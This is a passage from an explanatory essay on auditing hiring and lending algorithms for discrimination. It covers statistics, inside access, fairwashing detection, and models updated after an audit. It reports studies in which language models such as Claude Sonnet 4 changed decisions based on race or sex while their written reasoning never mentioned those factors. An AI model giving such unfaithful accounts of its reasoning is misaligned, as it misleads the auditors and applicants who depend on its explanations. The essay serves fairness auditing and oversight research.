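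The total number of people needed depends heavily on the size of the gap. Detecting a 10-point gap (50% and 40%) takes about 770 people, and a 2.5-point gap takes about 12,500. If the auditor tolerates a gap of 2 points and wants to show that the true 5-point gap exceeds that, $d$ shrinks to 3 points and she needs 8,700 people. Selective tools require larger samples if she cares about the impact ratio. Rates of 10% and 9% give the same ratio as 50% and 45%, but detecting the difference between 10% and 9% takes about 27,000 people.

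The auditor can easily submit 3,100 queries to software that reads CVs, but she needs 3,100 realistic CVs to do so. To test a tool like the one our applicant faced, the auditor would need recordings of 3,100 people playing the games. The company is the most likely source of either kind of data, so she may depend on it even if she never asks to see the model.

A company may prefer to give an auditor very little data. Cen and Alur point out that an auditor can start by presuming either that a tool complies or that it doesn't. If she presumes compliance until the data prove otherwise, the company does best by handing over few records, because a small sample will seldom prove anything. If she presumes noncompliance, the company has to supply enough data to change her mind. The rules for Local Law 144 mention a "statistically significant" audit but don't specify which presumption applies. Under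 a presumption of compliance, no amount of data could produce a statistically significant finding that a fair tool is fair.

### Small groups and combinations

An auditor who uses real applicants' records can't choose how many applicants are in each group. The table shows how many she needs to detect the same 5-point gap when the group with the 45% pass rate is a smaller share of the applicants.

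| Smaller group's share of applicants | Applicants needed | Of whom in the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,100 | 1,560 |
| 10% | 8,600 | 860 |
| 5% | 16,400 | 820 |
| 2% | 39,700 | 790 |

The auditor still needs nearly 800 people from the smaller group, however many she adds from the larger one. If she can choose her inputs, she does better to sample the two groups separately. Singh and colleagues show that the best split is in proportion to the standard deviation of outcomes within each group, which here is almost half and half.

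A typical pymetrics job has only about 86 applicants known to be Black. At the tool's usual pass rates, that leaves a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way on the gap between White and Black applicants. No auditor could reliably detect a 5-point gap from those applicants, with or without the model's weights. If the auditor ran other people's recorded gameplay through the same model, she would measure the gap only among those people, as pymetrics did in its own tests before release.

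Combining traits makes the groups even smaller. New York's audits already cover 14 combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. Adding five age bands and a yes-or-no question about disability would make 140. With 10,000 applicants, each combination would have about 71 people on average, but applicants aren't evenly distributed, so some would have fewer.

Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate the minimum size, which rises with the tool's overall rejection rate. If a tool rejects 90% of people overall, even a group whose members are all rejected needs at least 35 people for the result to be statistically significant. A tool that rejected every group at a 90% rate would reject all 35 by chance about 2.5% of the time. If the tool rejects half of all people, nine rejections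 in a group of ten are enough.

For small groups, Ferrara and colleagues replace the usual formula with a simulation. They start by assuming that all patterns of results are equally likely, update that assumption with the observed counts, and draw many possible pairs of selection rates from the result. They then report the range covering the middle 95% of the gaps between the paired rates. This range accounts for the size of the group, but for a group of ten it will often be too wide to support a conclusion.

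### Choosing which questions to ask

An auditor who samples at random uses many queries on cases that reveal little. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) developed a way to choose more useful queries when auditing a language model. They fit two small models to the answers received so far. One gives the largest gap between groups that is consistent with those answers, and the other gives the smallest. The auditor then queries the language model on the texts where the two small models disagree most, refits both with the new answers, and repeats until the two gaps are close.

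They tried this on a detector of hateful comments and on a commercial model, GPT-4.1-mini, that guessed people's occupations from short biographies. They measured the gap in AUROC, a score for how well a model ranks things. For the hateful-comment detector, AUROC is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen hateful comment as worse than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows how many queries each method needed to bring its average error below a chosen limit.

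| Test | Error limit | Random sampling within groups | Chosen queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.02 | 5,956 | 144 |
| Hateful comments | 0.05 | 452 | 80 |
| Biographies | 0.02 | 1,748 | 340 |
| Biographies | 0.05 | 212 | 148 |

The 41-fold saving in the top row is the figure most likely to be quoted, but it is unreliable because the 95% interval for random sampling runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries, and the researchers deliberately built a large gap of about 0.14 into that detector. The last row is even weaker evidence because the true gaps for biographies were only about 0.02 to 0.045. An auditor who made no queries and reported a gap of zero would have been within 0.05 of the true value.

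A gap in AUROC also differs from a gap in selection rates. Measuring an AUROC gap requires knowing the right answer for every text, which an employer seldom has for the people it rejected. Hartmann and colleagues note that an earlier method for choosing queries to measure selection gaps does not scale to language models. Their own method needs repeated training on graphics processors, which they acknowledge is in tension with their aim of helping auditors who have little money. Still, the savings at the stricter limit suggest that an auditor with only black-box access can sometimes do much better than random sampling.

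### How much inside access adds

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026) reports experiments that varied what the auditor could see, how many queries she could make and how much computing she could use.

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that answer yes or no, each on 5,000 artificial people from its own randomly generated population. Every person had five features, including which of two groups they belonged to. During training, the researchers rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, so the gap in treatment varied widely across classifiers. They then measured each classifier's true gap on another 10,000 artificial people.

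A further neural network, called a probe, played the auditor. It received a batch of queries with the classifier's responses and had to estimate the gap. It learned on 1,155 of the classifiers, and the researchers tested it on 253 that it had not seen. They repeated this with different amounts of each resource:

- **Access:** the yes-or-no answers alone, then also the raw score behind each answer, then also the values inside the classifier's three hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.
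- **Data:** 4, 10, 50 or 100 queries, half from each group.
- **Compute:** a probe with a target size between 500 and 200,000 adjustable numbers.

With reasonably large probes, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while more access cut it by only 1 to 3. In line with the arithmetic above, Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is a difference between averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs.

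Larger probes also helped, by 0.02 to 0.10, but I would not rely on that figure because a real auditor can easily subtract one average from another.

 With 100 queries, the smallest probes were also just one neuron wide, which can't have helped them.

The finding about access is more believable, though the experiment was small. The people were artificial, the classifiers were tiny, and every classifier took group membership as an input, unlike pymetrics's models. The auditor never had more than 100 queries, far fewer than the 3,100 needed to detect a 5-point gap. With thousands of queries, inside access would presumably add even less to an estimate of the gap. Goyal and colleagues say their results do not represent every kind of audit.

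They think an auditor who wants to measure a gap could bargain for more queries if a company refuses to open its model. The company might object to that too, since outsiders can use ordinary queries to copy a model's behaviour or extract some of its training data.

### When the answers are false

Suppose the auditor can no longer trust the outputs. She tests the tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and it passes 500 of the men and 400 of the women. Before sending her the results, the developer hides this 10-point gap by changing 100 of the women's rejections to passes. She finds no gap, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. If she tests ten times as many people and the developer falsifies the same share of results, she still finds no gap, but the margin falls to 1.4 points, which makes her more confident in the wrong figure.

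Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor could catch this kind of cheating. They trained another 1,500 small classifiers, again with five input features. To give a false response, the developer received a query about one person and returned the classifier's response to someone else. The researchers chose a stand-in who got the opposite answer with about the same confidence and otherwise resembled the first person as closely as possible. Half of the responses were false, and the researchers tested whether the probe could identify them.

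Given only the yes-or-no answers, the probe had an AUROC of about 0.50, meaning it distinguished false responses from honest ones no better than chance. Neither more queries nor a larger probe helped. A bare "no" looks the same whether the classifier rejected this person or the developer substituted someone else's rejection. To detect the substitution, the auditor would already have to know how this classifier treats similar people.

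Inside access raised the AUROC. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first hidden layer 0.05. The first hidden layer is nearest the input, so it plausibly keeps traces that later layers lose of whose data went in.

These gains bring the average to about 0.69, well short of reliable. If the suspicion scores of honest and false answers follow bell curves with the same spread, a probe that flags 10% of honest answers will catch about 28% of false ones. Among the 2,000 answers in the example, it would flag 190 honest answers and 28 false ones. The average includes probes trained on very few queries, though, and performance improved with more training queries, up to about 100 per classifier.

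The result also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a variant of the experiment, the researchers used the most similar person with the opposite answer as the stand-in and didn't match the confidence. These stand-ins tended to be borderline cases with scores close to zero, so the raw score alone was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly. A developer could cheat more thoroughly by running a separate, fairer model for the auditor. That model's internal values would match every query, so inside access to it would not expose the swap. This is why some researchers look for proofs that the audited model is the one in use.

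Cen and Alur wrote in 2024 that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. That holds only if the auditor is querying the same system that applicants face, and they list ensuring this as a problem for future work. Casper and colleagues were right to worry about developers who adjust their systems' outputs, although the experiment suggests that access to a system's internals only partly solves the problem.

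An auditor can also check some of the vendor's answers without inside access. She could pick past applicants at random, ask their employers which recommendation each applicant received at the time, and compare those recommendations with the answers the vendor gives her now. But if they differ, the vendor may say it has since updated the model.

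## Why finding the cause of a disparity takes inside access

An auditor with honest answers and a large enough sample can establish that a tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women. Our applicant would still not know which features of her play lowered her score, whether those features are relevant to the job, or whether the vendor could have built a fairer tool that worked as well.

### What outputs can settle in court

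These questions matter because a court works through them in order. Relman Colfax, a law firm that examined the online lender Upstart, sets out the steps for credit cases in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024). The law on credit at the time followed much the same pattern as employment law.

| Step | Evidence needed | Do outputs settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model cause a disproportionate adverse impact on a protected group? | The model's decisions and each person's group | Yes |
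| Does the model serve a legitimate business need? | What happened later: who repaid, who did the job well | No |
| Is there a less discriminatory alternative that also serves the need? | Training data, later outcomes, and the means to build and test other models | No |

An auditor could collect a million decisions without learning whether any of them was right.

### Changing one detail at a time

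Outsiders can still learn something about causes by changing only one detail of an application and comparing the model's answers. If a model reliably recommends a CV under the name Emily and rejects it under the name Lakisha, the name caused the difference. Comparing each CV with its own copy also removes chance differences between applicants, so the test can detect small effects.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 language models 24,024 paired job postings and required a yes-or-no answer on whether to offer a phone screen. The direction of the bias reversed between model generations, so test results for an old model may not apply to its successor.

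In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations, explicitly stating each candidate's sex, race and disability. Among candidates with the same qualifications, models trained to follow instructions picked women 13% more often than men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. The impact ratios are about 0.88, 0.93 and 0.94, which all pass the four-fifths rule.

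The format of a test can itself create a gap. Many auditors show a model two CVs and make it choose one. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that this forced choice produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 across 41,717 paired comparisons. The ratio came from the test itself, including the position of each CV, although it looks like evidence of severe discrimination. Running every pair in both orders would expose part of the problem.

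### What a changed name misses

A hypothetical lender's model uses income and postcode but not the applicant's name. It approves 70% of applicants from the north of a city and 40% of those from the south. Most White applicants live in the north and most Black applicants in the south.

| Applicants | Approved in the north | Approved in the south | Approved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 56 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 64 of 100 |
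| Black | 14 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 46 of 100 |

The impact ratio is 0.72, but changing the name on an application never changes the answer. An auditor who relied on changing names to test the system would therefore report equal treatment.

Changing the postcode would expose the cause, but the auditor has to think of trying that. She would also not know whether the lender can justify using the postcode. The lender has a defence if people in the south repay less often than people in the north with the same income, but only a weak one if they repay equally often, and she needs the repayment records to find out which is true.

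CVs contain many such stand-ins. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 4,000 variants of 100 neutral, nameless CVs from Singapore. The variants added languages, hobbies, volunteering and student activities typical of four ethnic groups and two sexes. The models could often infer the candidate's background from these details, and they favoured those associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

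*PopResume* (2026) points out that swap tests reveal a disparity but do not separate the routes by which it arises. Inserting a trait into a CV also breaks the trait's normal links with the rest of the CV. For example, women's CVs are more likely to show a career break, but putting a woman's name on a man's CV does not add one. Sometimes an outsider can't even find out how a system uses its inputs. In Barcelona, the vendor kept its matching logic from both the employment agency and Galdón-Clavell.

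### Searching for a fairer model

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about many people, because they make different mistakes. A developer can therefore look for a fairer model that is just as accurate. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) defines a less discriminatory algorithm as one that a reasonable person would expect, in future use, to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates between groups.

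To search for one, the developer divides its data into three parts. It trains perhaps 100 models on the first part, each with a different random starting point or a different sample of the data. It then measures every model on the second part, plots accuracy against impact ratio, and picks one. The third part, which played no role in the choice, shows whether the improvement holds up. The plot might include these five models:

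| Model | Accuracy | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 80.0% | 0.72 |
| A | 80.1% | 0.79 |
| B | 79.8% | 0.86 |
| C | 77.0% | 0.93 |
| D | 80.4% | 0.70 |

Model A is fairer and more accurate than the current model, while Model D would make the disparity worse. Model B is harder to judge because it is much fairer but scored 0.2 points lower on accuracy. If the developer measured accuracy on 2,000 people, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so B may not really be less accurate. Even if it is, the difference may be too small for anyone to notice.

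Laufer and colleagues tried such searches on two public datasets. On US data about who earns more than $50,000 a year, picking the model with the smallest gap out of 100 reduced the gap by an average of 4.5 percentage points for decision trees and about 1 point for random forests when tested on new people. The random forests also became slightly better at the task. On a much smaller set of German credit data, where the gap was tiny to begin with, the search did not reliably reduce it.

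The random-forest search picked the model that was fairest on new people only 37% of the time. The rest of the time, the developer would have rejected a fairer model in good faith. Laufer and colleagues therefore doubt that the law should punish a company for rejecting a fairer model, as the EEOC's 2023 guidance suggested it might.

Our applicant's lawyer couldn't run the search for an alternative without the company's training data, and would most likely have to demand that data in a lawsuit. The lawyer might build a rough copy of the tool by sending it many queries, but neither its answers nor the model's weights show which past employees did well. Without that information, nobody can measure how accurate an alternative is.

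Even then, good figures would not prove much. Laufer and colleagues show that someone who holds all the data can almost always construct a rule with perfect accuracy on one dataset and no disparity on another. For example, the rule could memorise the names of the good employees in the first dataset and accept every applicant in the second, but an employer could not use it to assess anyone new. Developers normally detect such rules by testing them on fresh data, but by the time of a trial both sides may have seen all the data. A court therefore has to judge whether an alternative is reasonable, for instance by asking whether it is much more complicated than the original.

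A company might object that a fairer model is bound to be less accurate. Laufer and colleagues work out when this is true. They score a model by the share of good applicants it accepts, minus $\lambda$ times the share of bad applicants it accepts, where $\lambda$ reflects how costly a bad choice is. A rule with no gap and at least the same score exists as long as the current model scores no more than

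$$U^* = 1 - \min\left[\frac{n_1}{n_+},\ \frac{\lambda n_2}{n_-}\right](b_1 - b_2)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two groups, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the shares of good applicants in each (with $b_1$ the larger), and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the total numbers of good and bad applicants.

If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women could do the job, and $\lambda$ is 1, the limit is 0.8, which here means judging 180 of the 200 people correctly. Arithmetic therefore doesn't explain the gap in a model with 90% accuracy or less, and few hiring models are likely to be more accurate than that.

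This result rules out one excuse, but it doesn't show that a developer could find a fair and accurate model using the information on a CV. The rule that reaches the limit uses perfect knowledge of who is capable, then rejects 20 capable men or accepts 20 incapable women to even out the rates. An employer that did this would be choosing by sex, which is illegal.

Computation can also limit the search. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the single least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. But a developer who knew the whole population could quickly find a model very close to the best one, so computational difficulty is also a weak excuse if the law requires only a substantial improvement. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers regulators with limited data a statistical test of the claim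 that no less discriminatory alternative exists.

### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart, a US company whose software assesses applicants for consumer loans, gave outsiders unusually deep access to its model between December 2020 and March 2024. The model used information about applicants' education. In early 2020 a campaign group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, concluded that people who had attended minority-serving colleges paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let Relman Colfax test the model as an independent monitor.

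Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and grouped them by graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the incomes so that minority-serving colleges, as a group, counted the same as the rest.

The monitor could retrain models on Upstart's borrower data, remove inputs and change the training settings. It found no evidence that any single input was a close stand-in for race, national origin, sex or age. Yet the model approved Black applicants markedly less often than White applicants, with an impact ratio below 0.90, the monitor's stricter version of the four-fifths threshold. A complex model can combine several seemingly neutral inputs into something that predicts race. The monitor's method could not test for that, so even with this much access, it could not rule out that the model was using race indirectly.

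Relman Colfax had more success finding alternatives to Upstart's model. Its *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes a search through many combinations of inputs and settings, and compares two of the resulting models with the one Upstart was using.

| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
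| Applicants who accept a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Lenders' expected profit | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Impact ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group |

The public report does not explain the error measure, which Upstart considers confidential, so readers can't judge how bad 4.8 points is. The monitor compared the 4.8 points with how much the current model's error varied between batches of test loans. If Upstart had tested that model on other batches, its average error would have stayed within 10 points of the reported figure about 68% of the time. Model 2's error fell inside that range, and the monitor considered it good enough, but Model 4's did not. With the larger number of batches that Upstart normally used, the range would have shrunk to about 5 points, and Model 2 would only just have qualified.

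Upstart preferred to test both models on the same batches and measure the difference between them directly. I think Upstart was right about the statistics, because if one model does slightly worse on nearly every batch, it probably is worse, even if both scores vary a lot from batch to batch.

The monitor's better point was that a real difference can be too small to matter. In one experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse than the model it was compared with on loans from the same years as the training data, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The monitor acknowledged that it had used later data, including the 2019 loans, to decide which inputs to remove, which weakens this evidence.

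The choice of standard matters because a developer tunes its current model to score well on a particular measure, so a fairer alternative will often score slightly lower. Relman Colfax, the monitor, warned that a company that requires an alternative to score as well as its current model may rarely or never adopt a fairer one, however elaborate its testing. Upstart replied that it depends on investors who are very sensitive to accuracy. The monitor accepted that a court might side with Upstart.

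They never resolved this disagreement. Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It rejected the proposed alternative because it considered the loss of accuracy unacceptable, according to a joint announcement by Upstart and the other parties. Upstart offered its own method, which the monitor did not validate. More data might have narrowed the disagreement a little, since the records covered only people who had received loans, and nobody knew how the rejected applicants would have repaid. But how much accuracy a lender must give up for a fairer result is a legal question that inside access could not have answered.

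### Reasons missing from the written reasoning

Upstart's monitor could list the model's inputs and remove some of them. This is harder with a language model that reads CVs, because it takes in whatever the applicant wrote. The model can produce a written explanation of each decision, but that may not make the auditor's job easier.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave commercial and open models CVs that differed only in signs of race or sex, along with instructions not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, the open models showed gaps of less than 2 percentage points. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gaps grew to as much as 12 points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. One model,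 Mistral Small 24B, went from 2 points to 11.

Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. Three commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they assessed candidates for a job at Meta with only a yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason in writing first, then came back when the instructions asked for only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the bias, but it was about as large after they deleted those statements.

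The researchers examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned either. An auditor who read only that reasoning would have seen no sign that race or sex affected the decisions.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Biases in the Blind Spot* by running an automated search on seven models. One language model reads 30 applications and suggests details that might sway a decision. The search then adds or removes each detail in hundreds or thousands of applications, and reports the details that change decisions but seldom appear as a justification in the reasoning. In hiring, it found unmentioned preferences of about 3 to 5 points for women and Black candidates, and one model favoured candidates who spoke Spanish.

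In a loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. For one applicant, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one version and as an acceptable risk in the other. In many other tests the models did mention the trait, so reading the reasoning can catch some bias, but the absence of any mention of race is weak evidence that race played no part.

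Outsiders can use the method without inside access, but it can find only the causes that a person or a model proposes to test.

### Changing a model from the inside

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias by editing the open models' activations. They averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, and took the difference as a "race direction". If $u$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups along it, the edit replaces each activation $v$ with

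$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

If White candidates average 2 along this direction and Black candidates average 6, the edit sets every candidate's value to 4 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers did the same for sex.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as Howard's or Georgetown's, even though the researchers had derived the direction from different texts. The edit lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The repair is promising, but most of the CVs came without detailed job descriptions, and the study compared only Black with White candidates and men with women.

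A successful edit shows that information along that direction affected the decisions. It doesn't explain why a company's name should make race matter more.

Inside access can also reveal differences that have no visible effect. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or White. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with White names, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But inside the model, the difference between the groups grew through most of its layers. When they added a greatly magnified version of that difference to the middle layers, nearly all of 32 approved applications with White names became rejections. Shifting rejected applications with Black names in the opposite direction seldom produced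 approvals. In another model, Qwen2.5, this imbalance was reversed.

The researchers conclude that checking outputs is not enough, and the results of Karvonen and Marks give some reason to worry that a different prompt could cause a hidden difference to affect Gemma's outputs. But the magnified signal was far stronger than any signal an applicant's name produced, so an auditor who failed Gemma on this evidence would be failing it for possible discrimination.

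The researchers also looked for the features that carried the racial difference. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's activations into parts a person can interpret. They found none that clearly represented race. The information may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders may have been too coarse.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) had more success with a direction that represents a person's expertise. Shifting activations along that direction changed hiring rates in all the models tested. The Gemma models' own decisions tracked this measure of expertise, but the Llama models relied on other attributes, so an explanation that fits one model may not fit another.

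Wang and colleagues came closest to tracing a bias to its source. They compared ten models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions and human preferences. This training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. In Olmo 3, the only model family in the study with fully open training data, the safety examples discussed the treatment of disabled people less often than that of women or racial minorities, and the model's internal values shifted in a matching pattern. The difference in coverage is a plausible explanation, but the evidence from training data comes from a single family. Outsiders have neither the training data nor the version from before this training for most commercial models.

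Developers, too, often cannot say why a large model made a particular decision. They can measure a bias, and sometimes reduce it, without explaining it. An employer that rents such a model is in a worse position because it usually can't inspect or edit the model. If our applicant asked why the software had turned her down, the employer could show her the model's written reasoning but would have no way of knowing whether that was the actual reason.

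## Whether the audited model is the model in use

Suppose an auditor gets honest answers from a large enough sample and finds that the tool passes men and women at the same rate. Our applicant applies eight months later, by which time the vendor may have retrained the model or the employer may have raised the cut-off. The audit describes how one version of the tool treated one set of people, but she may face a different version, among different applicants.

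### Honest reasons for a different result

In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) give several ordinary reasons for a company to change its model. A growing business may collect more data than a simple model can use, a volatile market may break the patterns the old model relied on, or a complex model may cost more to run than it is worth. They add that a thorough audit can take several months, so the model may be out of date before the report appears. An employer that screens CVs with a rented language model may not control when the model changes. Gao and colleagues found that the direction of bias reversed between generations of such models.

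The audit result can also change without any change to the model. Suppose a tool passes 60% of applicants with experience in the trade and 30% of those without, whatever their sex. In the year of the audit, half of the men and half of the women have experience, so 45% of each group pass and the impact ratio is 1. The next year, the employer recruits through a club of former apprentices, nearly all of them men, and the share of male applicants with experience rises to 90%. As a result, 57% of men pass but still only 45% of women, and the ratio falls to 0.79.

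Employers also change the cut-off. In the earlier example of two bell curves, the ratio was 0.82 when half of the applicants passed and 0.64 when a tenth did. An employer that interviews half of its applicants in a quiet month and a tenth in a busy one will get both ratios from the same model.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lets an employer rely on an audit for a year, however often the vendor updates the tool. The employer must post the date it began using the tool, but does not have to post which version the auditor tested or when the vendor last updated it.

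The audit normally uses records of past applicants, and in one of the rule's examples an employer provides three years of them. The city's FAQ, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), sets no time period for the data and calls for an explanation only if the audit leaves some of it out.

Three years of combined records can hide a recent change. Suppose the same number of people apply every month and 50% of men pass each month. Women pass at 47.5% for 33 months, then at 35% for the three months after an update. The ratio of women's pass rate to men's is now 0.70, but it is 0.93 over the full three years. The employer can post the 0.93 figure and use the tool for another year.

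A new client may have even less evidence about the model it will use. Pymetrics trained a separate model for nearly every position. The city lets an employer that has never used a tool rely on other employers' results, and doesn't require that they were hiring for the same type of job. If the city counts all of a vendor's models as one tool, an employer could post an audit that includes no output from the model it is about to use.

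### How much one audit rules out

A company could also change its model on purpose after the audit. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) works out how well a single audit can prevent this.

They start with a fixed list of people. The auditor checks the tool's answers for $B$ of them. Afterwards the company must keep those answers but may change all the others. However well the auditor chooses, the company can then widen the gap between two groups' selection rates by at least

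$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}}$$

or by nothing if $B$ is larger than $N$. Here $N$ is the number of people whose answers would widen the gap if the company reversed them: everyone in the favoured group whom the tool rejected, plus everyone in the other group whom it accepted. $s_{\max}$ is the size of the larger group.

If the tool accepts 60% of 500 men and 50% of 500 women, the gap is 0.10. There are 200 rejected men and 250 accepted women, so $N$ is 450. If the auditor checks 100 people, the company can raise the gap by 350/500, or 0.70, to 0.80. If she checks 400, the company can still raise it by 50/500, or 0.10, to 0.20.

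Those figures overstate the auditor's protection, because they assume that she checks only rejected men and accepted women. Such a sample would be useless for measuring the gap. Verma and colleagues show that an auditor who also wants an accurate estimate has to give up some of her protection. A sample of 400 that matched the true rates would contain 80 rejected men and 100 accepted women, and the company could reverse its answers for the 270 rejected men and accepted women outside the sample. The table gives the largest possible gap after such reversals for both kinds of sample.

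| People checked | Checks chosen only to block changes | Representative sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 800 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

This is an odd worst case. A tool with a gap of 0.80 might accept 400 of the 500 men and no women. The employer would surely notice how poorly the tool judged applicants and question paying for it. The theorem shows only that such a gap would be consistent with the auditor's records.

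The theorem also assumes that the population stays the same, but an employer gets new applicants every year who were not on the auditor's list. Last year's checks would give them no protection if the company could give any answer to anybody.

### Models with less freedom

No real company has that much freedom, because a model has to apply some pattern to everyone. Logistic regression, for instance, gives each input one weight and adds up the weighted inputs, so its answers for a few dozen people largely determine its answers for the rest. When Verma and colleagues restricted the company to logistic regression on the COMPAS data, it could hardly widen the gap once the auditor had checked more than about 50 people, even if she picked them at random.

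*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) finds on several datasets that the possible change after a random audit grows with a model's capacity, which is roughly the variety of answer patterns it can produce. For the highest-capacity models, no way of choosing whom to check beats random sampling. But on two of the datasets, the models that predicted best had fairly low capacity, so a company that wanted the most room to change its model after an audit would probably have had to accept worse predictions.

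Ajarra and Basu propose a way for a company to change its model after an audit without changing the gap. The company tells the auditor what kind of model it may switch to, she works out which candidates would leave the gap unchanged, and the company picks one of those. This is less rigid than holding the company to the model she tested, which would also stop an honest company from improving it.

By the paper's bound, the number of answers the auditor needs grows slowly with the number of candidates, rising by about half when the candidates go from 100 to 10,000. In its experiments, the owner of a logistic regression planned to replace it with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 answers, the estimated gap was off by about 2.3 percentage points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 points on data about school students.

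They also prove that the method fails when there is no limit on the patterns a class of models can produce, though any model a company could run has some limit. A bigger weakness is that somebody still has to check that the company chose from the approved list.

### Comparing two sources

In the cases so far, the company has answered the auditor's questions with its real model. But if it runs the interface that she queries, it could use one model for her and another for applicants. Researchers call this fairwashing, which means making a system look fair to an examiner when it isn't fair in use. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggested that access to a model's internals exposes only some fairwashing.

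An auditor can't tell a fair company from a dishonest one by asking more questions through the same interface, because the dishonest company could give the same answers as the fair one. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues make this argument formally in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* and propose that the auditor compare the interface with a second source that the company does not control. The ordinary website could be that source, provided that the company can't tell when a visitor is an auditor.

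The two sources rarely match perfectly. In a hiring audit, for example, the auditor's interface might have a field for gender while the public application page takes only a CV. To match cases across the two, the auditor has to guess each applicant's gender, perhaps from the first name. Some guesses will be wrong, so some mismatches will appear even if the company is honest.

The test allows for some wrong guesses. Suppose the guesses are right 94.2% of the time and the auditor cross-checks 127 cases. If the company is honest, she would find about seven mismatches on average, and more than 12 only about 3% of the time. If she finds more than 12, she has reason to think that the two sources are running on different models.

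Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tried this in a simulation with US census data. The company's real model predicted who earned more than $50,000 and had an impact ratio of 0.24 for women compared with men. The answers the company gave the auditor had a ratio of 0.83, so an auditor who relied on them alone would have passed the company. With 127 cross-checks in a total of 750 queries, the test detected the difference 70% of the time. About 340 cross-checks made detection nearly certain, but using queries for cross-checks makes the estimate of the ratio less accurate.

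The detection rate ranged from 37% to 80% across the four kinds of altered answers that the researchers tried. A company might well escape detection in one such check, but repeated checks would make detection much more likely. A company with a 30% chance of escaping each check would have less than a 3% chance of escaping three independent ones.

The researchers made the auditor's task easier by giving everyone in the simulation's data one of 20 common French first names. Gender is easier to guess from names like Emma and Arthur than it would be from the names of applicants to a large New York employer. The auditor also has to measure the accuracy of her guesses with outside data, such as a census. If she relied on the company's figure, the company could exaggerate the error rate to explain away any number of mismatches.

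For the tool our applicant faced, the second source could be the employers' records of which applicants the vendor had recommended. The auditor would need to know which version of the model produced each recommendation. Otherwise the auditor couldn't tell an honest update from fairwashing, because the test shows only that the two sources differ, not why.

### Reference data of the auditor's own

An auditor without a second source could instead ask about cases for which she already knows the right answer. A company that alters its answers to look fair will usually make some of them wrong, and too many wrong answers would make her suspicious. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies how well this works.

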